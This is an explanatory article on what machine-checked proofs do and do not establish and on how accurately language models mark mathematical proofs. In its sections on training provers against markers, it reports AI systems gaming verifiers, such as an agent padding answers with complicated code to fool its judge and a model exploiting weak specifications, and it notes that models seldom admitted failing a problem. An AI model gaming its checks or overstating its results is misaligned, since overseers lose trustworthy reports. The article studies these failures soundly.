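  decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes and `level` is the compression setting, a number from 0 to 255. The function `decompressSingle` returns either an error or `.ok` with the bytes it recovered. So if you compress fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte) at any setting and then decompress the result, you get the original back exactly.

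Testing can't establish this, because there are about 4.3 billion different four-byte files, and each further byte multiplies that number by 256.

The size limit comes from how Claude built the proof. Lean requires a guarantee that a recursive function will stop, and a common solution is to give the function "fuel", a counter that goes down at each step and stops the function at zero. Claude picked a size for which it could show that the fuel would not run out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. A theorem for DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib, lets the caller choose the limit instead. But the slides for de Moura's March talk still describe the result as proved "for every possible input", next to a theorem that excludes files of a gibibyte or more.

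The theorem is also weaker than "this is a correct compression library". A compressor that does nothing satisfies the same kind of equation:

```lean
def lazyCompress (data : ByteArray) := data
def lazyDecompress (data : ByteArray) := data
example (data : ByteArray) : lazyDecompress (lazyCompress data) = data := rfl
```

The equation therefore doesn't guarantee that files get smaller or that other programs can read them. It also applies only to compressed data that lean-zip produced, so it doesn't cover data crafted by an attacker. Other theorems in the project cover some of the steps inside the compressor.

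The theorem is about a Lean rewrite, so proving it could not have revealed faults in zlib, the C library that most people use. The change log on zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists one such fault, in versions 1.2.8 through 1.3.2, that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

### Two faults outside the proof

In April, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz fault, tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until something breaks. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, because the Claude agent running the tests might have given up early if it had known the code was verified.

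Sixteen fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 malicious files modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two faults that a 156-byte ZIP file can trigger.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the compressed size of each file inside. Lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size, so a header that listed a size of several billion gigabytes crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program does this check first. Nobody had written any theorems about lean-zip's archive reader.

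The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It does this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If a header claims that n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 = 2^{64} + 23 \;\longrightarrow\; 23.$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program can write the file's contents past the end of that space. Attackers often exploit this kind of error to take over a machine.

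Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which relates two functions as defined in Lean's logic. In that logic, a byte array is a finite sequence without an address, and evaluating a function never runs out of memory. Gopinathan's title is still fair from a user's point of view, because a user runs the whole program and a bug in any part of it does the same harm.

To address the fault in the archive reader, someone can write a specification for the reader and prove that the code meets it, as with the rest of the program. The runtime fault requires either fixing the C++ code and trusting it, or proving properties of the machine code that runs.

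### The model and the machine

A proof about a real system has the following structure:

1. A model has a certain property. Lean can check this.
2. The real system behaves like the model in every respect that matters for the property. This is an empirical claim.
3. So the real system has the property.

The error bound for mathematical claims therefore needs another term. Let M be the event that the system departs from the model in a way that matters. Then

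$$P(\text{claim wrong}) \le P(W) + P(K) + P(A) + P(M),$$

where W is still an unfaithful statement, K a failure of the checking and A a fault in the axioms. Better kernels can't reduce P(M). Engineers reduce it by testing the real system, or by modeling it in more detail.

A model can also fail because of what it leaves out. De Moura gives the example of an AI system that rewrites an encryption library and adds a branch that depends on the secret key. The output is always correct, but the running time varies slightly with the key, so an attacker who measures it can learn something about the key. A theorem about inputs and outputs would still hold. To rule out the leak, the model has to include timing.

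It is good practice to state such gaps as hypotheses in the theorem. Avigad and colleagues did this for a system that certifies computations for blockchains. They translated into Lean the parts of the code where they thought subtle errors were most likely. They didn't translate the code that gathers messages from all the components, but assumed in the theorem that it works. Readers of the theorem can therefore see what still needs testing.

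How well the formal model fits the code matters less to someone who only wants to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes. A programmer can confirm each bug in the real code, even if the model is poor. But Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. Bugs may remain wherever the model differs from the code.

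### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about machine code from 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and come with small test programs that pass arbitrary input to some of their functions. Claude turned these tests into 239 theorems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem states that the compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

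*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs written in Rocq rather than Lean. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. While trying to prove the theorems, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

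These are much stronger results than any number of tests, but they have limits:

- The test programs are single-threaded, so the theorems don't cover bugs that arise when several threads run at once.
- A function that returns a wrong answer without crashing satisfies the theorem.
- A function that no test program calls isn't covered.
- The proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V chips, in a model of Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips and with a different version of the C standard library. Their machine code is different, so the theorems don't carry over to it.

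Some of the project's other theorems are about more than crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format, and a compressor that did nothing would not meet that standard.

A security firm has started on x86, which is harder to verify. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete run of an x86 program under Linux. One difficulty was the function that compares two texts. It takes 14 instructions in the library that Anthropic used, compiled for RISC-V, but 316 instructions, with 45 jumps, in the common x86 library, because programmers have optimized that version for particular processors.

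The x86 theorem assumes that the processor is the same model as in the team's development machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It also allows the program to get stuck or crash before its own code starts. A defective chip or a second program that tampers with memory would violate an assumption without making the theorem false.

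When a proof relies on a model of a chip, somebody also has to read that model. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the kernel checks, and about 26,000 lines of specifications and chip model, which people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are several times what people have to read for the classification of finite simple groups, and a mistake in the chip model could affect every theorem that depends on it.

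### Two Higgs doublets

In physics, the model is a set of equations. The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, it is a "doublet", a pair of complex numbers at every point in space. Some proposed theories have two doublets and a potential, V, that assigns an energy to each combination of the doublets' values. If V has no lower limit, the fields can keep falling to lower energies, so the theory has no stable vacuum. Physicists therefore want to know which versions of V have a lower limit.

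Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a widely cited paper in 2006 on the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential. In March 2026 Joseph Tooby-Smith, who founded a Lean library for physics, reported in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* that the 2006 paper contains an error that invalidates its main theorem on stability. Tooby-Smith knew of no earlier case in which formalization had exposed a nontrivial error in a physics paper.

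The problem is that a potential can have a lower limit in every direction without having one overall. A simplified example shows how. Keep one real number from each doublet, a and b, and let

$$V = b^4 - ab.$$

V has no lowest value, because when b is fixed at 1, V = 1 − a, which falls without limit as a increases. Yet V does have a lowest value along every straight line from the origin. On such a line, a = sp and b = sq, where p and q fix the direction and s grows, so V = s⁴q⁴ − s²pq. If q isn't zero, the first term eventually outgrows the second, so V has a lowest value on that line. If q is zero, V is zero all along it.

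When p and q are both positive, the lowest value on a line is −p²/(4q²), which decreases without limit as q approaches zero. Each line therefore has a lower bound, but no single bound holds for all of them. Confusing these two claims is a quantifier mistake, which is easy to make in words but which Lean rejects in a proof.

The mistake affects only borderline potentials. If the fourth-degree part of V is positive in every direction, then V is bounded below by either standard. Many practical calculations will therefore remain valid, but any that used the 2006 conditions in borderline cases need rechecking.

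Lean can check every step from the formula for V to the conditions for stability, but not whether nature has a second Higgs doublet. The Higgs particle that physicists at CERN announced in 2012 fits theories with one doublet or two, and only further experiments can decide between them. The formula also leaves out quantum corrections, which change the potential. The stability theorem doesn't address the physical question of whether the formula is accurate enough without them.

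### Which scientific claims a checker can handle

Most scientific papers mix claims of several kinds, and a proof assistant can help with part of each.

| Kind of claim | What a proof assistant can check | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation, such as the conditions for a stable potential | Every step from the equations to the conclusion | Whether the equations describe nature |
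| Algorithm, such as compression | What the modeled program does on every allowed input | Whether the real machine fits the model |
| Statistical inference, such as a 95 percent interval for a drug's effect | The method's error rate under its assumptions, and the arithmetic | Whether the data meet the assumptions |
| Measurement, such as a particle's mass | The calculation that turns readings into a result | The readings and the instrument's calibration |
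| Causal claim, such as that exercise improves mood | Whether the effect follows from the data and an assumed causal structure | Whether the causal structure is right |

In statistics, a correct theorem can easily give a wrong answer when its assumptions don't hold. Suppose a laboratory takes 100 readings with a known standard deviation σ. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, their average has a standard error of σ/10, and the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either way contains the true value 95 percent of the time. Lean can check the proof of this. But suppose the instrument updates only once every four readings. Then the theorem doesn't apply, because the laboratory has only 25 independent values, each recorded four times. The true standard error is σ/5, twice as large, and the interval contains the true value only about 67 percent of the time.

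Causal claims face a stricter limit. Let X measure how much people exercise and Y their mood, both scaled to have average 0 and standard deviation 1. Exercise might affect mood, with Y = 0.6X + 0.8E, where E is independent random noise, or mood might affect exercise, with X = 0.6Y + 0.8E. If everything is normally distributed, the two theories predict the same survey data, no matter how many people take part. Yet making people exercise more would improve their mood only under the first theory. Lean could check a proof that the survey can't show which theory is right, but choosing between them requires an experiment or outside knowledge.

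Nobody has published a measurement of what share of scientific claims can be formalized. Google DeepMind's Formal Papers can't provide one because they are mainly mathematics and computer science. The share would also depend heavily on what counts as formalizable. A typical paper in experimental biology would score close to zero if the whole of a claim had to be a theorem, but most papers with any statistics would qualify if one checkable calculation were enough. For a useful figure, researchers would have to draw papers at random from several sciences, list the claims in each, and record which parts of each claim could be proved and which needed data.

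## Olympiad proofs marked by language models: how accurate a weak verifier is

Lean could check a proof of almost any problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, but people still mark the scripts. Contestants write in ordinary language, and a script can earn one point for a useful first step or six for a proof with a small gap, whereas Lean would reject both. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains how the coordinators, who mark the scripts, agree on each score. They use a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders, and consult one another to keep the marks consistent.

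Language models now do much of the marking of AI-written proofs, and several studies have measured how often the models mark incorrectly.

### From Lean to ordinary language

The best AI result at the 2024 contest came from a formal system. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, and a companion geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days of computing. The programs solved neither combinatorics problem. Such problems often involve games and arrangements that are easy to picture but tedious to formalize. In one example from Axiom Math (2026), an argument that the team considers obvious took 2,054 lines of Lean.

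A year later, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the students' time limit, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Each scored 35 points, which is gold level. Harmonic's prover Aristotle also reached gold level that year, with proofs in Lean. Models available to the public did much worse, scoring below 40 percent in the tests reported in *MathArena* (2025). Some of the marking was improvised, and the coordinator recalls company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking for marks.

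By 2026 the IMO was too easy to separate the best systems. Huawei and RedNote both announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. RedNote says it submitted its solutions to the organizers for marking. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other AI models and reported full marks of 42 points for each. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 mark anonymous solutions to the same six problems, so the scores are only as reliable as those two models' marking.

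### How a model marks a proof

The simplest method is to give a language model the problem and the written proof, and ask whether the proof is correct. Many systems add a rubric. The marker in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. The marker in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) works without a reference solution. It lists the flaws it finds, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal error.

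A model may give different verdicts on the same proof, so most systems have it review each proof several times. Taking a majority vote works badly for errors that are easy to overlook. If a model detects an error in 40 percent of its reviews, a majority of five reviews will detect it only 32 percent of the time.

Pessimistic verification rejects a proof if *any* review finds an error. If each review catches a real error with probability d and reports a false one with probability f, then for n independent reviews

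$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) = 1-(1-d)^n, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-f)^n.$$

With d = 0.4, five reviews catch the error 92 percent of the time. If f is 0.02, the method accepts 90 percent of correct proofs. But with 64 reviews, the number Shao and colleagues use for their hardest problems, it would accept only 27 percent. Running many reviews therefore requires a model that very rarely reports errors that aren't there.

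*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting made almost no difference, while pessimistic verification kept improving with more reviews. The best version reads the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error, so it rejects proofs with obvious mistakes quickly and reads the others more closely.

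They tested this on IMO-GradingBench, a collection by Luong and colleagues of 1,000 AI-written solutions with human marks. Any solution that scored less than the full seven points counted as incorrect. With a single review, GPT-5-mini accepted 92 percent of the correct proofs and about 34 percent of the incorrect ones. With the progressive method, those figures fell to 85 percent and 18 percent.

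In the progressive method, the model checks each part of a proof up to three times. If its misses were independent, only about 4 percent of incorrect proofs (0.34³) would pass, but 18 percent did. The model evidently overlooks some errors every time, so repeating the check does little to catch them.

### Compared with human markers

The largest of the main studies, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), found that models can mark proofs with close to human accuracy. Thirteen judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges were former IMO contestants or had reached the last stages of selection. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3 percent of the time, and the majority verdict of five attempts agreed 90.8 percent of the time. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64 percent, slightly more than GPT-4.1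 did.

The human baseline of 90.4 percent is the rate at which two judges agreed when both marked the same proof. It isn't the accuracy of one judge. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2, \qquad p \approx 0.05.$$

The same reasoning gives GPT-5 an error rate of about 6 percent. Both estimates are too low if people and models tend to overlook the same subtle errors. This seems likely, because most disagreements between judges arose when one had missed an error. GPT-5 also did worse on harder material, agreeing with the human verdict on 83.6 percent of 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

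Awarding partial credit is harder than deciding whether a proof is correct. In IMO-GradingBench, models sort solutions into four classes, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution. The best model that Luong and colleagues tested chose the right class 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 25 percent. Their own marker, which is given a reference solution, had a correlation of 0.93 with human marks on difficult problems. But that correlation was calculated from the average marks of 14 models over 30 problems, so marks that are too generous and too harsh can cancel out, and the marker could rank the models well while misjudging many individual proofs.

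For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs by planting errors in model solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count much more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. Several models marked too high. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro's marks averaged 1.4 points too high out of seven, and Kimi K2.5's more than two.

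Reference solutions made no significant difference in the Open Proof Corpus, probably because its markers only had to classify each proof as correct or incorrect. One serious error is enough to classify a proof as incorrect, but choosing between three points and four also depends on how much each step is worth.

Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then judge which argument was fairest. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 0.63 with this method, up from 0.45 with a majority vote. But the method requires a reference solution, so it can't be used for new theorems.

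### How often an accepted proof is correct

Someone who relies on a marker mainly wants to know what share of the accepted proofs are correct. Let c be the share of all submitted proofs that are correct, a the share of correct proofs that the marker accepts, and b its false accept rate. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ca}{ca + (1-c)b}.$$

If 300 of 1,000 proofs are correct, a marker that accepts 90 percent of correct proofs and 10 percent of incorrect ones will accept 270 correct proofs and 70 incorrect ones. So about 79 percent of the 340 proofs it accepts are correct.

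On harder problems, a smaller share of the accepted proofs is correct, even if the marker is just as good, because fewer of the submitted proofs are correct. In the Open Proof Corpus, the best model solved 92 percent of the Irish olympiad problems but only 18 percent of those from the IMO shortlist, from which the contest's problems are chosen. With this marker, 99 percent of the accepted Irish proofs would be correct, but only 66 percent of the accepted shortlist proofs.

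The marker usually gets worse on harder problems too. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested newer models on AI-written proofs in advanced mathematics. The table combines its error rates with those from two other studies. The last column assumes that 30 percent of the submitted proofs are correct.

| Marker | Correct proofs accepted | Incorrect proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
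| GPT-5-mini, one review, olympiad proofs (Huang and colleagues) | 92% | 34% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive method, olympiad proofs (Huang and colleagues) | 85% | 18% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort (*AdvancedMathBench*) | 79% | 27% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (*AdvancedMathBench*) | 94% | 51% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (*AdvancedMathBench*) | 96% | 62% | 40% |
| Step-by-step checker, research proofs | 8 of 11 | 0 of 10 | Too few proofs to say |

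Claude Opus 4.8 accepts nearly every correct proof, but it also accepts most incorrect ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct. GPT-5.5 rejects more correct proofs but is more useful as a filter. Both models are from the first half of 2026, and later ones may mark better.

The last row comes from *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which describes a system that checks a proof one step at a time. The system caught all ten invalid proofs, while the simpler methods it was compared with repeatedly approved some of them. But ten proofs is a small sample, and a checker that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 6 percent of the time.

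### What markers get wrong

A flawed proof of a true statement is especially hard to catch. Dekoninck and colleagues give an example by the model DeepSeek R1, in which a, b and c are positive numbers with abc = 1. The task amounts to proving that

$$S = \frac{a+b}{a+b+1}+\frac{b+c}{b+c+1}+\frac{c+a}{c+a+1} \ge 2.$$

Let T be the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c. The model's argument goes like this:

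1. S ≥ 3 − T/3. This is correct.
2. T ≥ 3. This is also correct.
3. Therefore S ≥ 3 − 3/3 = 2. This doesn't follow, because a larger T makes 3 − T/3 *smaller*.

For a = 8 and b = c = 1/√8, T is about 3.41, so step 1 shows only that S is at least 1.86. The inequality is true, so testing it with numbers would not expose the error in the proof, and a marker has to notice that one inequality sign points the wrong way.

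Markers are even more tempted to make this mistake on problems with a numerical answer, because they can see that the answer is right and read the argument less carefully. In the Open Proof Corpus, OpenAI's o3 had about as many correct answers as Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a valid proof was also required, o3's score dropped to 59.5 percent, while Gemini lost only about 8 percent of its score.

Other faulty proofs sound more rigorous than they are. Grok 3 Mini checked a geometric claim on specific triangles, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and concluded that the claim held for all acute triangles. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from 2004 in more than 15 solutions, many of them unrelated to geometry, usually where it seemed unable to continue the proof. The models also seldom reported that they had failed to solve a problem, doing so in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect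 solutions.

Models often mark their own work poorly. Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues compared were least accurate when marking their own proofs. Having a different model mark the proofs avoids that particular weakness.

Markers also reject correct proofs. Luong and colleagues found that their marker was too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions. The step-by-step checker rejected a research proof that divided by certain matrix entries, because the stated definition allowed those entries to be zero. A human expert had accepted the proof because the entries are always positive in practice. Formalizers also run into unstated conventions of this kind.

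A rejection can also be right for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 percent of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, but only 55 percent with an explanation that matched the experts' findings. An author who receives one of the other rejections may spend hours looking for a mistake in the wrong place. Some tests cannot detect this difference. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests verifiers on known errors in research papers. A language model counts an error as found if the verifier flags the right theorem or a part of it, so a mistaken complaint about that theorem could count as a success.

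Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking models to prove statements known to be false. Any claimed proof is then wrong, so nobody has to find the faulty step. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) does this with statements that recent papers have refuted. A language model still classifies the responses, but it only has to decide whether each one claims a proof, and it agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses. This method tests how honest a prover is, but it can't replace marking when nobody knows whether a statement is true.

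### Training a prover against a marker

A marker can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning that trains a model to write proofs. Shao and colleagues trained a marker on proofs that experts had scored, then used it to train DeepSeekMath-V2 in this way.

At first they rewarded the marker only for giving the same score as the experts, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing faults. To prevent this, they trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The second model's average rating of the quality of the marker's reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marker's scores were no less accurate.

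The prover also learned to assess its own work. About three quarters of its reward depended on the proof, and the rest on how honestly and accurately it described the proof's faults. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers ran many reviews of each new proof and used the confirmed faults to train the marker further. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely.

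The final system solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the marker's own grades. They show that designers can use a weak marker to train a strong prover, at least when they keep improving the marker.

Training against a fixed marker is riskier because a wrong proof that the marker accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. In a simple version of the problem from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to turn six digits into six pairs of digits according to a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A model that gets only that pair right receives full reward, so learning the other five doesn't increase its reward.

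Training a prover can greatly raise a proof marker's false accept rate, even if the marker doesn't change. Suppose that 10 percent of the prover's wrong proofs contain a kind of error that the marker always misses, and that the marker catches all other errors. Its false accept rate is then 10 percent. If training makes the missed errors more common, so that half of the wrong proofs contain them, the rate rises to 50 percent. If 30 percent of all proofs are correct and the marker accepts 90 percent of those, the share of accepted proofs that are correct falls from 79 to 44 percent. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the marker's error rate afterward.

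Experiments have found this kind of exploitation. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to put increasingly complicated code in its answers, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong ones. Adding a check on the answers' style stopped this. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained on reasoning tasks can learn to satisfy a verifier without doing the intended reasoning.

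A model can exploit even a formal verifier if the statement to be proved is weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs with machine-checked proofs. The rate of verified solutions rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the model had learned to exploit specifications that didn't fully describe the task. As a result, some programs with valid proofs didn't do what the problem asked.

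### A fallible marker that reads everything

Human marking is less reliable than these comparisons suggest. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that human markers had accepted and GPT-5 had rejected under the progressive method. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the human markers had missed. Nine more had minor errors, and the other two rejections made no sense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections made no sense, so the result doesn't extend to every model.

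Formalization has shown that referees of research papers miss errors too, and careful reading takes a long time. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who met at Harvard for two days to assess AI-written research proofs, a job that normally takes half a year or more. They accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some cases were so borderline that the final scores depended partly on chance. By comparison, GPT-5 marked the 292 test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus for about $118, or 40 cents each.

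An imperfect marker that reads every paper can find more errors than a perfect one that reads very few. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error. Formal Papers covers roughly 2 percent of the mathematics papers on arXiv. A perfect checker with that coverage would read 20 papers and find about four of the errors. A marker with the error rates of GPT-5-mini under the progressive method would read all 1,000 and find about 163. A marker that caught only 38 percent of errors, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on advanced proofs, would still find 76.

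These rates come from much shorter texts than most research papers, so the real numbers could be far lower. The marker would also wrongly reject 120 of the 800 sound papers, and someone would have to check all 283 rejections. This would take less work than refereeing 283 papers from scratch, because the reader can start from the reported error. Shao and colleagues likewise found it easier to check a reported fault than to find one.

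The marker is much less useful to someone who needs to rely on a particular theorem. About 37 of the 717 papers it accepted, or one in 20, would still contain a serious error, and its verdicts would not show which ones. The reader would know which papers had serious errors only among the 20 that the perfect checker had read.

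## Combining weak verifiers with each other and with Lean

Someone who has only unreliable verifiers can combine the verdicts of several, or use Lean to check the parts of an argument that it can. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach with a system called Weaver. Human verifiers are slow and expensive, and Lean can't process every mathematical proof, so the researchers asked how much reliability they could get from many language models together.

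### What a second and third opinion are worth

Suppose three verifiers each accept 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of incorrect ones, and half of all answers are correct. If one verifier accepts an answer, the answer is 80 percent likely to be correct. If all three accept it and their errors are independent, the figure is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.2^3}=\frac{0.512}{0.520}\approx 98.5\%.$$

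If the three always err together, the second and third opinions add nothing, and the figure stays at 80 percent.

Real verifiers fall in between. If the three always agree on 39 percent of the answers and judge the rest independently, all three accept 62.4 percent of correct answers and 8.3 percent of incorrect ones. An answer that all three accept is then 88 percent likely to be correct.

The 39 percent comes from a measurement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. A standard formula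 converts n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For Kohli's panel this gives 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Cleverer weighting closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

*SynthAVE* (2026), on labeling products for online shops, reports nearly the same result. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from another developer helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model. Neither task is mathematics, and some of the "errors" in Kohli's task are cases on which people also disagree. But if a wrong proof looks right, several models will probably accept it for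 the same reason.

### How Weaver weighs its verifiers

In Weaver's main experiment, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers scored every answer. Some verifiers were language models that gave a yes or no. Others were reward models, which developers train to score responses by how much people would like them. Weaver then works as follows:

1. It puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns them into yes-or-no votes. The cutoffs come from a handful of questions with known answers, about 1 percent of the total.
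2. It discards verifiers that vote the same way almost every time, unless nearly all the answers really are correct or incorrect.
3. It estimates the accuracy of each remaining verifier from how often it agrees with the others.
4. It combines the votes into a probability that each answer is correct, and submits the answer with the highest.

The third step needs hardly any known answers, which may seem impossible. Take a simple case in which half the answers are correct, errors are independent, and each verifier is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

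$$2\,P(\text{agree})-1=(2a-1)(2b-1).$$

Suppose the first and second verifiers agree on 74 percent of answers, the first and third on 58 percent, and the second and third on 56 percent. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If most of the verifiers are better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90, 80 and 60 percent, respectively. Weaver solves equations like these for all its verifiers at once, with separate accuracies for correct and incorrect answers.

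These accuracies determine the weights. A yes from the 90 percent verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, and a no divides them by 9. For the other two, the factors are 4 and 1.5. If the best verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds are 9/(4 × 1.5), or 1.5 to 1 in its favor, although a majority vote would reject it.

Both calculations assume that the verifiers' errors are independent. If two poor verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, they agree often, and Weaver's method counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

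| How the answer was chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Best average score from ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

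Weaver closed most of the gap between taking the first answer and having a perfect verifier. It also slightly beat a single answer from OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model of the time, which averaged 86.7 percent. But the test used competition mathematics problems and exam questions with short answers that can be compared with a key, so it doesn't show how well Weaver would judge a proof.

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. The model kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by 99.97 percent, or by about 97 percent when generating the answers is included. Such a small model may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

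### What later work found

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *FUSE* that the independence assumptions fail in practice. Weighting verifiers by a formula that relies on independence did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings. Their own method chooses the cutoffs that make the resulting votes look as independent as possible, which one can measure without known answers. It roughly matched Weaver on answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. However, Weaver scored 64.1 percent on GPQA Diamond in their rerun, compared with the 72.1 percent first reported.

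Combining verifiers helped little on harder questions. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 50 answers to each of 649 very difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A random pick was correct 52.1 percent of the time, Weaver's pick 51.2 percent and FUSE's 54.3 percent. Differences this small could be due to chance. Estimating weights is worthwhile only if the verifiers differ in quality. On 123 olympiad problems, where the nine verifiers were about equally good and nearly independent, a plain average scored 63.8 percent and Weaver 62.1 percent.

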